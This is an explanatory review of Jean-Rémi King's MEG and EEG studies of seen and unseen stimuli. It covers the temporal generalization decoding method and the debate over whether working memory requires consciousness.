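# Jean-Rémi King's studies of conscious and unconscious processing and working memory

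## The question, the theories and the method of temporal generalization

When an experimenter flashes a faint striped pattern and asks which way it leaned, participants who report seeing nothing may still guess correctly more often than chance. The brain therefore takes in some information that the person does not notice, and neuroscientists who study consciousness want to know how it processes noticed information differently. The difference might be how far the information travels through the cortex or how long it stays there. Jean-Rémi King, a cognitive neuroscientist, spent the first part of his career working on ways to measure both.

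King took his doctorate under Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. In January 2014 he defended his thesis, *Signatures électro-magnétiques de la conscience dans le cerveau normal et pathologique* (King, 2014), which covers healthy volunteers and patients in vegetative and minimally conscious states. According to his curriculum vitae (King, 2023), he worked at New York University from 2015 to 2018, in collaboration with the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies, and joined Meta in 2018. His website now describes him as a researcher at the CNRS, the French national research agency, based at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and seconded to Meta AI, where he leads a team that compares brains with AI models, mostly on language.

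### One trial of a masking experiment

A participant watches a screen on which a grating, a round patch of blurred light and dark stripes, appears at some angle for a small fraction of a second. This grating is the target. Another image, the mask, follows immediately and often keeps people from noticing the target. The screen then stays empty for most of a second until a clearly visible grating, the probe, appears. The participant has to say whether the probe is turned clockwise or counterclockwise from the target, even when it feels like guessing (a forced choice). The participant also rates the target's visibility, for instance from 0 for completely unseen to 3 for clearly seen.

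The rating measures what participants believe about their own perception, while the forced choice measures how well they can use the target regardless of that belief. Someone who guesses will be right about half the time. Over 200 trials, that means about 100 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 120 correct answers would be hard to explain by luck. Because the probe comes after a delay, a correct answer also requires participants to hold the target's tilt in working memory, the short-term storage of information for use in a task.

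Experimenters include some trials that have a mask but no target. If a participant rates most of those 0 and most real targets higher, the ratings are informative. A trial that contained a target but was rated 0 is called unseen. This label describes only the participant's report, since a cautious person may well answer 0 after a faint glimpse.

### What two theories had predicted

In *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Brief Maintenance of Seen and Unseen Sensory Information*, King, Pescetelli and Dehaene (2016) set out the definite predictions that theories of consciousness made about such trials, then tested them. One of these theories is the global neuronal workspace, which Dehaene helped to develop. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised modules that work in parallel, plus a network, including frontal and parietal cortex, that can take up a module's content, amplify it,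 maintain it and make it available across the brain. Information becomes conscious when this happens. On this account, an unseen image leaves a response in the visual modules that is too weak to recruit the network, so the brain neither maintains the image in that network nor broadcasts it.

Victor Lamme, who later sat on the jury for King's thesis, and Pieter Roelfsema distinguished conscious from unconscious processing differently. In recurrent processing theory, an image first sets off a forward sweep, in which each visual area passes its signal up to the next. Consciousness depends on the areas then sending signals back and forth, which sustains the activity. An unseen image may set off the whole forward sweep, perhaps as far as the high areas, but typically doesn't start this sustained exchange.

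So the theories disagree about how far the activity evoked by an unseen image can spread through the brain, but agree that the image should not leave a lasting trace in the higher areas. Much of the evidence was consistent with this shared prediction. According to *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, a 2017 paper King co-wrote, unnoticed images influence the response to later ones for only a few hundred milliseconds, and unseen stimuli typically do not produce late and sustained brain activity.

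Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto (2011), in *Working memory without consciousness*, then challenged the view that working memory needs consciousness. Their participants retained the orientation of a grating they had rated as unseen, even while visible distracters appeared on the screen. Afterwards, they judged better than chance whether a visible probe was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise from the grating. The memory lasted several seconds, roughly ten times as long as unconscious influences usually last. If the result holds, either working memory does not need consciousness, or the participants were more conscious of the gratings than their ratings suggest.

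Even taken at face value, the finding does not necessarily refute either theory. King and colleagues pointed out that the information might pass through a long series of areas, each active only briefly, so that it lasts for a while without any area sustaining it. This would be compatible with recurrent processing theory. They also pointed out that a visual area might maintain the information without passing it on, which would be compatible with the workspace theory. Button presses cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the participant gives the same answer in both cases. Distinguishing them requires following the information inside the brain and checking, from moment to moment, whether the same pattern of activity still carries it.

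### Temporal generalization, step by step

King and Dehaene (2014) describe the temporal generalization method in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*. It works on recordings with many sensors and fine timing. Much of King's work used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity at the scalp, millisecond by millisecond. A processing stage here means a set of neural sources that are active together and carry information for some time before or while another set does. The magnetic fields from each stage form a characteristic spatial pattern across the sensors. Different stages usually produce different patterns, so the analyst can detect a change of stage without locating the sources in the brain, which is hard to do with MEG.

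Take many trials of two kinds, say with and without a target, and write x(t) for the list of all sensor readings on one trial at time t. Decoding means training a statistical model to tell the two kinds apart from these readings. A linear decoder does it with one weight per sensor. The analyst looks for the weights w(t) that make the weighted sum

w(t) · x(t)

come out high when there was a target and low when there was none, and repeats this separately for every time t. With a reading every few milliseconds, that gives a few hundred decoders for each participant.

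Next comes the test, on trials that the decoder has not met. The analyst applies w(t) to the readings from its own moment t and also to those from every other moment t′, and each time computes an AUC, the area under the curve. The AUC has a simple meaning: it is the probability that a randomly picked trial with a target gets a higher weighted sum than a randomly picked trial without one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The scores go into a matrix,

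G(t, t′) = P[ w(t) · x(t′) with target > w(t) · x(t′) without target ],

with a row for each training time and a column for each testing time.

King and Dehaene prefer the AUC to plain accuracy because a decoder trained at one moment and tested at another may put all trials in the same class. Its accuracy then falls to chance even if it still ranks the trials correctly, whereas the AUC depends only on the ranking. The decoder also has to be tested on new trials, because noise in MEG changes slowly. A decoder trained at 200 ms and tested at 210 ms on the same trials could succeed by picking up their noise, without any information about the target.

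A toy example with three sensors and three time points shows what the matrix adds. Suppose first that a single stage carries the information throughout, and that a target adds a signal of 1 to the first sensor at 100, 200 and 300 ms. The signal pattern is (1, 0, 0) each time, so all three decoders have the weights (1, 0, 0), and each works equally well at all three time points. If the noise level gives an AUC of 0.8, all nine cells of the matrix are 0.8.

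Now suppose that three short stages relay the information, with the patterns (1, 0, 0) at 100 ms, (0, 1, 0) at 200 ms and (0, 0, 1) at 300 ms. The decoder trained at 100 ms again has the weights (1, 0, 0). At 200 ms the signal is on the second sensor, which has zero weight in this decoder, so the weighted sum is only noise on both kinds of trial and the AUC is 0.5.

| Trained at | One lasting code, tested at 100 / 200 / 300 ms | Chain of short codes, tested at 100 / 200 / 300 ms |
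|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 200 ms | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.8 / 0.5 |
| 300 ms | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.8 |

In both matrices, all three cells on the diagonal, where training and testing times coincide, are 0.8. Ordinary decoding over time yields only this diagonal, so it would give two identical flat curves and couldn't show whether one stage had held the information throughout or three had held it in turn. The cells off the diagonal distinguish these cases. In a full matrix, a lasting code fills a square, while a chain of stages leaves a band along the diagonal whose width indicates how long each stage lasts.

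If the stage from 100 ms came back at 300 ms, after a different one at 200 ms, the diagonal would again stay at 0.8, but the two corners of the matrix farthest from it would also have high AUCs. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the decoder systematically ranks the trials in the wrong order, because the pattern has returned with its sign reversed. The analyst can also train and test on different sets of trials. In 2016, for example, King and colleagues trained decoders on all trials of an experiment with gratings, then tested them separately on the trials in which the grating was unseen.

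### A relay and a plateau in the response to sounds

King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014), in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, studied a case where theory predicted both shapes. Nine volunteers listened to groups of five sounds while a 306-sensor MEG machine recorded their brain activity. In some groups all five sounds were the same; in others the fifth differed (a local oddity). In each block, one kind of group made up 80% of trials, so the other kind was unexpected, even when it consisted of five identical sounds. This design separates a change within a group from a break with the pattern of the whole block. The researchers expected the odd sound to set off an error signal that passes quickly from area to area, and the unexpected sequence to engage working memory and therefore produce stable activity.

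The matrices were much as King and his colleagues had expected. The odd sound was decodable for about 400 ms, with a peak AUC of 0.70 at 120 ms, but each decoder generalized for only about 100 ms on average, which produced a diagonal pattern. The unexpected sequence was decodable from roughly 150 ms until the recording ended at 700 ms, with an AUC of 0.66 at 350 ms. Most decoders did about equally well at most moments in that period, which produced a nearly complete square. The fit was imperfect, because a decoder trained on the odd sound at 114 ms scored 0.71 at that moment but 0.34, below chance, at 200 ms. This reversal could come from inhibition after excitation, or from current flowing the other way through the same tissue. Because of the reversal, King and his colleagues accept only the period from 150 to 450 ms as an unambiguous chain.

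The sound experiment did not compare seen with unseen stimuli, and its nine participants were all awake, so its connection to consciousness comes from other work. The early response to an odd sound survives inattention and even loss of consciousness, whereas the late response to a surprising sequence depends heavily on whether the person notices the surprise. In his thesis, King also found that patients in a vegetative state had impaired late and sustained responses to sounds. The experiment could not establish whether the plateau was the content of working memory or the process of updating it. Together, these findings only suggest that unconscious processing is a relay and conscious processing a metastable plateau, which holds steady for some hundreds of milliseconds before giving way.

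### Why a moving code can be useful

A relay can hold several successive images at once, even though each stage is active only briefly. King and Wyart (2021) showed this advantage in *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant*. They recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) while participants watched about 5,000 gratings, shown in sequences of eight with a new one every 250 ms, and analyzed data from 15 people. The orientation of each grating remained decodable from about 50 to 950 ms after it appeared, long after the next ones had replaced it on the screen. At any instant, the researchers could decode between two and five successive orientations.

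The matrices showed a series of parallel diagonals that did not overlap. Each orientation decoder generalized for only about 75 ms on average, so while the newest grating occupied an early stage, the one before it had already moved to a later stage. Storing all the gratings in one fixed pattern would have blended them. An image's position in the chain of stages also indicates how long ago it appeared, so the order of events needs no separate code.

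King and Wyart then simulated more than 1.5 billion simple networks to find out which could produce such dynamics. Only two designs did so with as few as four types of connection. In both, units that EEG cannot detect hold the information, and the wave of activity that EEG does detect marks only the updates, when an image appears or disappears. A diagonal temporal generalization matrix therefore shows only that no *measurable* pattern lasts. The brain may still store the information in a way that the sensors miss. The simulations covered only simple hierarchies, and the experiment tested only one rate of presentation. Because EEG is noisy, the count of two to five images is a lower bound.

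### Limits of the method

The brain does not necessarily use the information that a researcher can decode from it. King and Dehaene point out that the primary visual cortex already contains everything needed to identify a face, but in a tangled form. A sufficiently powerful nonlinear decoder could extract the identity from there, even though the brain has not yet recognized the face. They therefore advise against very powerful decoders. A linear decoder can only find information that a weighted sum brings out, and neurons further along could plausibly compute such a sum. This makes it more credible that the brain uses the information, but does not prove it. King and Dehaene suggest a stricter standard, under which a decoder should match the participant's performance and fail on exactly the same trials.

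In the sound experiment, King and colleagues measured how long a decoder generalized by counting the time points at which it performed significantly above chance. A weak signal falls below the significance threshold sooner than a strong one, even if both last equally long. Unseen images tend to evoke weaker late responses than seen ones, so a shorter generalization on unseen trials could mean that the response was weaker, that it ended earlier, or both.

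Variable timing can also make a chain of short stages look like a lasting code. If the three-stage sequence starts earlier on some trials and later on others, then at 200 ms some trials will be in the first stage, some in the second and some in the third. A decoder trained at that moment learns a mixture of the three patterns, so it also does fairly well at 100 and 300 ms. The matrix fills out towards a square, although no stage lasted long on any single trial. One remedy is to filter out slow changes in the signal and repeat the analysis. Activity that lasts for hundreds of milliseconds on a single trial is a slow signal, so its generalization should disappear, while short bursts with scattered timing should mostly survive the filter. King and colleagues ran this check on their recordings of seen and unseen gratings, removing everything slower than two cycles per second.

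## The 2016 experiment on seen and unseen gratings

The participants were young adults, each of whom completed 840 trials in the MEG scanner. King and colleagues report scanning 20 people and excluding four, who had fewer than ten trials rated 0, had fewer than ten rated 3, or had not finished the training. That would leave 16, but their description of the source analysis counts 20 participants, so the four may have been in addition to the 20.

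The target grating stayed on the screen for 17 ms. After a 50 ms gap, the mask, a radial pattern, appeared for 117 ms. Targets had a contrast of 25, 75 or 100%, and some trials had no target (0% contrast). The target's stripes had one of six orientations. The probe appeared 800 ms after the target and was always tilted 30 degrees from it. Participants indicated the direction of this tilt with the left hand, then gave the visibility rating with four fingers of the right. The experimenters also varied the fineness of the stripes (spatial frequency) and their position within the patch (phase), which were both irrelevant to the task.

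Participants gave a visibility rating of 0 on 74% of the trials without a target and a higher rating on 93% of the trials with one. They judged the tilt correctly 85% of the time, and their accuracy rose with their visibility ratings. On unseen trials they were right 58% of the time, which was just significantly above chance (p = 0.036).

That 58% rests on very few trials. If the four contrasts were equally frequent, which King and colleagues do not state, each participant had 630 trials with a target. On average, participants rated about 7% of these trials 0, which gives roughly 44 unseen trials per person. Guessing would produce 22 correct answers, and 58% is 25 or 26, so the effect is only three or four extra correct answers per person. One person's score can easily vary that much by chance, so only the group average counts as evidence.

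Participants also seem to have differed a lot in accuracy. The standard error of 5 percentage points implies that individual scores typically lay 20 points or more from the mean, whereas guessing on 44 trials would typically put them only 7 or 8 points away. Perhaps some participants had far fewer unseen trials than others, or made much better use of targets they had rated 0. The effect is probably still real. In *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect*, Vadillo, Soto and colleagues (2026) repeated the original 2011 task with 531 people and found that they answered correctly on 55% of unseen trials.

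### From the early response to the delay

The shortage of unseen trials matters less for the decoding, because only the testing, not the training, depended on them. King and colleagues averaged the results over an early period (100 to 250 ms after the target), the delay (300 to 800 ms) and a short period after the probe (900 to 1,050 ms). They chose these limits because invisible stimuli in several earlier studies had evoked responses only until 250 or 300 ms. Around that time, visible stimuli typically set off ignition, which in workspace theory is the sudden, self-sustaining rise in activity that marks entry into consciousness.

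In the early period, the researchers could decode every feature of the target, including those that participants could ignore. Trials with and without a target were distinguished with an AUC of 0.88. For orientation, the decoder's average error was 0.066 radians (about 4 degrees) lower than that of guessing, a small difference but highly significant across participants.

Because contrast and visibility might be correlated, King and colleagues measured the effect of contrast among trials with the same visibility rating, and the effect of the rating among trials with the same contrast. Early on, the target's presence was easier to decode when the target had more contrast (R = 0.33), while visibility had hardly any effect. From about 180 ms, presence was easier to decode when participants gave a higher rating (R = 0.24), and the influence of contrast disappeared during the delay.

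The separation is not complete. A decoder trained to predict the rating itself was already slightly above chance in the early period (R = 0.07) and did little better in the delay (R = 0.08). This analysis did not hold contrast constant, so contrast may explain part of the early success. Preparation for the finger press is unlikely to have contributed, because the median rating came 2,330 ms after the target and the researchers detected no motor activity before 1,070 ms.

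After 250 ms, decoding of contrast, spatial frequency and phase quickly fell to chance. Presence, orientation and visibility remained decodable through the delay, with an AUC of 0.73 for presence and a gain of 0.032 radians for orientation. Participants had to remember or report these three features, so the brain may keep what the task requires and drop the rest. King and colleagues call this an incidental finding, because they never ran a version of the task in which contrast or phase mattered. The evidence is particularly weak for spatial frequency, because its AUC was only 0.53 to begin with and even a partial decline would have made it undetectable. Contrast was more decodable at first, so its disappearance is more informative.

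### Presence and orientation on unseen trials

The results for each rating show why presence and orientation need separate treatment. For presence, King and colleagues compared targets with each rating to all trials without a target.

| Feature and period | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence, early (AUC) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Presence, delay (AUC) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
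| Orientation, early (radians) | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| Orientation, delay (radians) | −0.009 (not significant) | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Orientation, after the probe (radians) | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.045 |

The central result of the experiment is the delay score of 0.64 for the presence of unseen targets. To reach it, the decoder must have found a trace of the target that the rating does not account for. Participants reported something on most trials with a target and few without, so a decoder could have learned only the brain activity that goes with reporting a target. Such a decoder would score below 0.5 here, because every unseen trial has the rating 0, while about a quarter of the trials without a target have a higher one.

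The forced choice depends on the target's tilt, however, and a trace of the target's presence need not include that. Early on, the orientation of both seen and unseen targets could be decoded. During the delay, the score for the orientation of unseen targets was slightly negative and did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.10). King and colleagues also ran a secondary "bias" analysis, which tested whether the decoded angles tended towards the target's angle. This gave a weak positive result (R = 0.083, p = 0.023), and they describe the orientation of unseen targets as maintained "at a barely detectable level". The result offers only slight support for that claim, since the main analysis found no significant effect.

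Orientation became decodable again on unseen trials after the probe appeared. The probe was always 30 degrees from the target, so a decoder that responded only to the probe would also get the target's angle roughly right. King and colleagues found that the target was decodable independently of the probe's angle (R = 0.093, p = 0.001), but that figure covers targets in general, so the result on unseen trials could still reflect the probe alone. If the recovery is real, the probe may have revived information that the visual cortex had kept in a form MEG cannot detect.

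Eye movements are another possible source of late orientation decoding. Mostert, Albers and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations*, asked volunteers to remember a grating for eight seconds during MEG. Their gaze drifted along the stripes by a quarter of a degree on average, starting about half a second after the grating appeared. The researchers could decode the grating's orientation from the MEG signal throughout the delay, but this lasting code disappeared when they trained the decoder on separate recordings without such eye movements. King and colleagues told their participants to fixate on a dot, but drifts this small can occur anyway. The problem mainly concerns the orientation of *seen* targets in the second half of the delay, since the main analysis found no orientation code for unseen targets in that period.

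### Six candidate mechanisms

King and colleagues listed six simple mechanisms that could produce a lasting trace of a target's presence. Under all six, unseen targets would remain decodable until the probe, and decoding would vary with visibility late in the trial but not early. The researchers simulated each mechanism by giving a few artificial sources a time course, mixing these at random into artificial sensors and adding noise. The mechanisms' predictions differ mainly in how the decoders generalize to other times, so the researchers compared these predictions with the measured temporal generalization matrices for each visibility rating.

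In the **single-stage** model, one set of sources encodes the target and then holds it, more weakly if the target goes unseen. This pattern never changes, so the matrix should be a filled square. The measured matrices instead had a long diagonal, and decoders for both presence and orientation performed significantly better at the time they were trained on than at other times, which a single stage could not explain.

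Most of the lasting information about unseen targets had left the earliest visual stage. This counts against the early maintenance hypothesis, in which that stage holds all targets but passes on only the seen ones. If the hypothesis were right, a decoder trained early in the trial should work at least as well late in an unseen trial as a decoder trained late. But early decoders of the target's presence had an average AUC of only 0.526 late in unseen trials, about 0.12 below that of the late decoders, and were reliably above chance only between 530 and 590 ms. Early decoders of orientation showed no significant effect.

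Under **re-entry**, a late stage holds every target equally well, and the early stage becomes active again only if the target is seen. Early decoders should then work again late in the trial for seen targets but not for unseen ones. King and colleagues found no such difference for presence (p = 1.000) or orientation (p = 0.101). This rejection is less secure than the previous two because the early pattern was barely detectable late in the trial, so they could easily have missed a small difference between ratings.

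The results did not fit late maintenance, the idea that the late stage holds unseen targets for as long as seen ones, only more weakly. If it did, a decoder trained in the middle of the delay should work throughout the delay, even on unseen trials. The presence decoder trained at 500 ms worked only from 330 to 660 ms. Decoders trained later could still detect unseen targets after that, so the information was still present but had moved to a different pattern.

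In the dynamic amplitude model, a long chain of stages relays the target, and each stage responds more weakly to an unseen target but for just as long. This fits the long diagonal, but late decoders of presence generalized for 288 ms on unseen trials and for 442 to 477 ms on the others (p = 0.010). Late decoders of orientation generalized for 94 ms on unseen trials and for 263 to 363 ms on the others (p = 0.037). Early decoders of presence generalized for 50 or 60 ms whatever the rating.

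The argument against this mechanism assumes that those measured durations are accurate, but the weaker late response to unseen targets could have shortened them by itself. The early decoders cannot serve as a control, because the early response was almost as strong on unseen trials as on seen ones. It therefore seems harder than King and colleagues suggest to rule out a chain whose late stages differ in strength but not in duration between seen and unseen targets.

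The last candidate, **dynamic maintenance**, is a chain whose stages are equally strong for all targets but persist only when the target is seen. On seen trials, the earlier stages would still be active when the later ones begin, so a decoder trained late would learn the patterns of both. On unseen trials, each stage would stop as the next one starts. The decoder should then recognize the earlier patterns, and so generalize backward in time, but fail at later moments, whose patterns it has never learned. But late decoders also generalized *forward* on unseen trials, and for longer than early decoders did, so at least some late activity evoked by unseen targets must have persisted.

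To check for variable timing, King and colleagues filtered out activity below 2 Hz. The diagonal did not change, but the late decoders no longer generalized to other times, so the persistence probably came from slow activity within single trials.

### The hybrid that remained

None of the six mechanisms fitted the data alone, so King and colleagues combined parts of them. In the combined model, the target passes through many stages in sequence, whether or not the participant reports seeing it. The first stages hold the information for only about 50 ms. The late stages are metastable, and their activity patterns last for about 290 ms on unseen trials and 440 to 480 ms on seen ones. The late response is also stronger when the target is seen. The early stage becomes weakly active again later in the trial, regardless of visibility.

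This means that seen and unseen targets go through the same sequence of stages and differ in how strongly and how long the late stages respond. King and colleagues found no point at which processing of the unseen target simply stopped. However, they did not test the hybrid on a new experiment, and it was bound to fit these data because they built it from the features that had ruled out the simpler mechanisms. The simulations also assumed that an unseen target never recruits a stage that a seen one does not, so they did not consider a separate unconscious route.

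The EEG study *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a long sequence, though it used a different task. Participants saw a stream of lines containing two small offsets in opposite directions, which may have cancelled out so that the lines looked straight. The offsets could still be decoded from 170 to 1,000 ms, through a succession of different activity patterns. Participants did not have to hold an unseen grating in memory, so the study is relevant only to the sequence part of the hybrid.

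### How far the information travelled

The claim that unseen targets reach the brain's higher areas depends on locating the sources of the signal, which is the weakest part of the experiment. Many different arrangements of sources can produce the same magnetic field at the scalp. Fourteen participants had brain scans from earlier experiments, but the researchers set one scan aside because of an anomaly in the temporal lobe. For six other participants, they used a standard brain scaled to fit the head.

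They compared trials with and without a target in five regions chosen in advance. The visual cortex responded first. A weak effect followed in the lower temporal cortex from 410 to 690 ms (average AUC 0.495) and in the upper parietal cortex from 430 to 800 ms (average AUC 0.496). Both values were statistically significant but barely different from 0.5. A value below 0.5 here means a weaker or reversed signal. In the two frontal regions, the effect became significant only after 1,090 ms, when the probe had already appeared. A search of the whole brain suggested wider activity, but they did not correct it for the thousands of places tested. The source maps for orientation were not significant during the delay after such a correction.

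These regional results also pool all targets, most of which participants had seen. The evidence for unseen targets is indirect. Decoders trained mainly on seen targets still work on unseen ones late in the trial, so the two probably share late sources, and the source maps place some of those in temporal and parietal cortex. A trace of the unseen target therefore likely gets beyond the early visual areas, but the evidence that it reaches frontal cortex before the probe is much weaker.

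The delay was also short. King and colleagues followed the trace for 800 ms and warn that the brain might store information differently over several seconds, for example with occasional bursts of activity separated by silence. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* reports an experiment with a delay of several seconds, in which the location of unseen targets was detectable in brain activity only from about 180 to 504 ms.

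## Whether the unseen images were unconscious, and how they could be stored for seconds

Whether a target rated 0 was unconscious depends on what the visibility rating measures. In *A model of subjective report and objective discrimination as categorical decisions*, King and Dehaene (2014) proposed that the brain uses the same noisy evidence for the rating and the forced choice but divides it differently. For the rating, it separates a stimulus from no stimulus, and for the forced choice, it separates one stimulus from another. The two answers can therefore disagree even if there is no separate unconscious system.

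### Two questions about the same evidence

Suppose the target, when present, is either A or B, and the evidence on each trial is a pair of numbers, one for each possibility. On average, the evidence is (0, 0) on a blank trial, (2, 0) when the target is A and (0, 2) when it is B. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects each number. On one trial, the evidence is (0.8, 0.2).

If half of all trials are blank and the rest are split equally between A and B, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 70% for a blank, 23% for A and 7% for B. The best answer to "Was there anything?" is no. The forced choice rules out the blank, however, and the odds of A against B are

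exp[2 × (0.8 − 0.2)] ≈ 3.3,

so a participant who guesses A will be right 77% of the time. If only a quarter of the trials were blank, the same evidence would make a target more likely than not (57%). The best rating would then change from unseen to seen, although nothing about the evidence or the forced choice had changed.

King and Dehaene tested one prediction of their model by gradually changing one symbol into another, at the limit of visibility. Participants' identification shifted almost linearly from one answer to the other when they did not see the symbol, but switched abruptly when they did. The example suggests that this happens because evidence on unseen trials lies close to (0, 0), where noise easily carries it across the line between A and B, while evidence on seen trials usually lies too far from that point for noise to do so.

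The model explains how people can guess correctly after reporting nothing, but it does not establish that they experienced nothing.

### What happens when the criterion moves

A person's criterion is the amount of evidence they require before reporting that they saw something. A cautious participant has a high, or conservative, criterion, and a participant who reports the slightest impression has a low, or liberal, one. If four targets evoke evidence of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a criterion of 1.5 gives an average of 1 for the unseen target and 3 for the seen ones. A criterion of 3.5 gives averages of 2 and 4. Both averages rise, although the brain's response to each target stays the same.

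In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) showed that this happens in real recordings. Participants watched a rapid stream of line textures, one of which contained a square on 75% of trials. In the first experiment, 16 people pressed a button whenever they noticed the square. An unpleasant tone and a small fine followed each missed square in some blocks, which encouraged a liberal criterion, and each false alarm in others. In the second experiment, 26 people instead used the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from 0 (no experience) to 3 (clear experience), much like the ratings in the grating experiment.

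The researchers expressed the criterion as a number, c, which is zero for a neutral observer, negative for a liberal one and positive for a conservative one. They measured sensitivity, the ability to distinguish targets from blanks, as d′.

| Experiment | Criterion c, liberal / conservative | Sensitivity d′, liberal / conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Button press | −0.30 / 0.73 | 2.12 / 2.39 |
| Perceptual Awareness Scale | −0.59 / 0.60 | 1.29 / 1.59 |

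The fines shifted the criterion a lot in both experiments and changed sensitivity much less. Fahrenfort and colleagues then decoded the square's presence from EEG, using the same decoders for both conditions. When they sorted the trials into seen and unseen, decoding was better under the conservative criterion, but the difference disappeared without the sorting. The effect was clear at 266 and 430 ms but absent at 137 ms, so it involves the later activity that claims about consciousness are usually based on.

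In the button-press experiment, the shift changed decoding on unseen trials, whereas with the scale it mainly changed decoding on trials rated 1 to 3. In simulations, a small shift in criterion mostly affected the unseen trials when participants were very sensitive or generally liberal, which may explain this difference.

Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, replied that researchers had known about these limits for decades and that the Perceptual Awareness Scale was never meant to be immune to them. They pointed out that punishment can distort almost any psychological test, as it would if a personality test fined people for answers that indicate introversion. They also objected to an instruction to press 0 only when "100% convinced" that there was no square, because it asks about confidence rather than experience.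 In their view, the study did not show how large the shifts are under the recommended instructions and without punishment.

Fahrenfort and colleagues replied in *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’* (2025) that their feedback was always truthful and that similar shifts occur when experimenters change only the proportion of targets. They also argued that acknowledging a confound does not remove it from the data. Most important for King's work, both sides agree that a rating of 0 cannot by itself show that a person was unconscious of the target. They disagree about how much this distorts ordinary experiments.

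### The criterion in the 2016 experiment

King and colleagues' participants gave 93% of targets and 26% of blanks a rating above 0. From these two rates, signal detection theory estimates the criterion as

c = −½ [z(0.93) + z(0.26)] = −½ [1.48 − 0.64] ≈ −0.4,

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity is the difference between the same two values, about 2.1. Both figures are close to those in the liberal condition of the button-press experiment. On average, then, participants were quite ready to report that they had seen something, which makes it less likely that their unseen trials contained many clear glimpses.

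The same model gives an estimate of how much this helps. In units of the noise's spread, an average target produces 2.1 units more evidence than a blank, but an average *unseen* target produces only about 0.2 units more. With the conservative criterion of 0.73, unseen targets would have averaged 1.1 units more than a blank. These are rough calculations from group averages, and individuals may have differed widely. King and colleagues may also have removed some of the most liberal participants when they excluded people with very few trials rated 0. In Fahrenfort and colleagues' simulations, small shifts affected unseen trials most when sensitivity was high and the criterion was liberal.

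Participants may also have pressed the wrong button. They rated only about 7% of targets 0, so if they pressed 0 by accident on just 1.5% of all target trials, they would have seen the target in about a fifth of the trials counted as unseen. That would be enough to produce the 58% accuracy in the forced choice.

The lasting trace of the target's presence is harder to explain this way. If activity during the delay followed the evidence behind the rating, unseen targets should have left about a tenth of the average trace, an AUC of roughly 0.52. Including the accidental presses raises the expected AUC to about 0.57, still below the measured 0.64. Large differences in criterion between participants might account for the remaining difference. If they don't, the brain kept some information about the target that the visibility rating did not use.

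### Tests that depend less on the criterion

Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, avoided the rating. Each trial had two intervals, and only one contained a masked grating. Participants guessed an orientation for both, then bet on the guess they thought more likely to be right. Someone who perceives unconsciously should guess well but bet badly. Participants instead bet as well as an ideal Bayesian observer with the same evidence, so Peters and Lau found no sign of unconscious perception. Fahrenfort and colleagues question whether such a bet measures experience, since choosing between two intervals amounts to another objective test.

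Vadillo and colleagues addressed the problem statistically in their large replication. Participants answered correctly on 55% of unseen trials after a two-second delay, and those who were more sensitive to the target's presence remembered better (r = 0.23). When the researchers extended this relationship to a hypothetical person with no sensitivity, the predicted accuracy was 52.1%, still significantly above chance. So a little over half of the above-chance accuracy is associated with the ability to detect the target.

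The remaining effect is about two extra correct answers in a hundred. Errors in measuring sensitivity could inflate it, because they flatten the regression line and raise its value at zero sensitivity. Vadillo and colleagues report excellent reliability for their measures, so this is less of a worry.

A Bayesian meta-analysis by Gambarota, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2022), *Unconscious Visual Working Memory*, also supports the existence of the effect. But its size varied between experiments, and the team traced some of this variation to how researchers manipulated consciousness and which memory task they used. They recommend that researchers define consciousness explicitly in future studies.

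### Remembering a location for four seconds

Stein, Kaiser and Hesselmann (2016) argued in *Can working memory be non-conscious?* that the results fit a combination of unconscious perception and ordinary conscious working memory. A participant might guess the answer as soon as the target disappears and then consciously remember the guess.

Darinka Trübutschek, King, Dehaene and their colleagues tested this possibility in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*. A faint grey square appeared for 17 ms at one of 20 positions on a circle, followed by a mask. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, a different letter appeared at each position. Participants named the letter where the square had been, then rated how visible the square was. The letters changed places from trial to trial, so participants could not prepare their spoken answer before the letters appeared.

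The 17 participants chose the exact position on 22% of unseen trials and 69% of seen trials, where chance was 5%. Accuracy on unseen trials was still 21% after the full four seconds, and a visible distracting square during the delay made no difference. In a second experiment, participants also had to remember one or five digits. Remembering five digits made their memory for unseen locations less precise but did not affect how often they answered within two positions of the target.

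With 20 possible answers, accidental button presses are a much weaker explanation than in the grating experiment. Participants would have to have seen the target but pressed the wrong rating in about 27% of the trials rated unseen, or roughly 12% of all trials with a target. Such mistakes are unlikely to be that common. Participants may still have rated some faint glimpses as unseen, but faint glimpses would probably lead to less accurate answers than clear sightings, so even more of them would be needed to explain the result.

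Trübutschek and colleagues ran a further test using MEG recordings from 13 of the participants. On seen trials, brain rhythms between 8 and 30 Hz weakened throughout the delay. They also weakened when participants saw the square without having to remember it, so the researchers took this as a general sign of conscious processing. If the correct answers on unseen trials came from targets that participants had really seen, or from guesses they consciously held, the rhythms should have weakened on those trials too, but the researchers found no such weakening.

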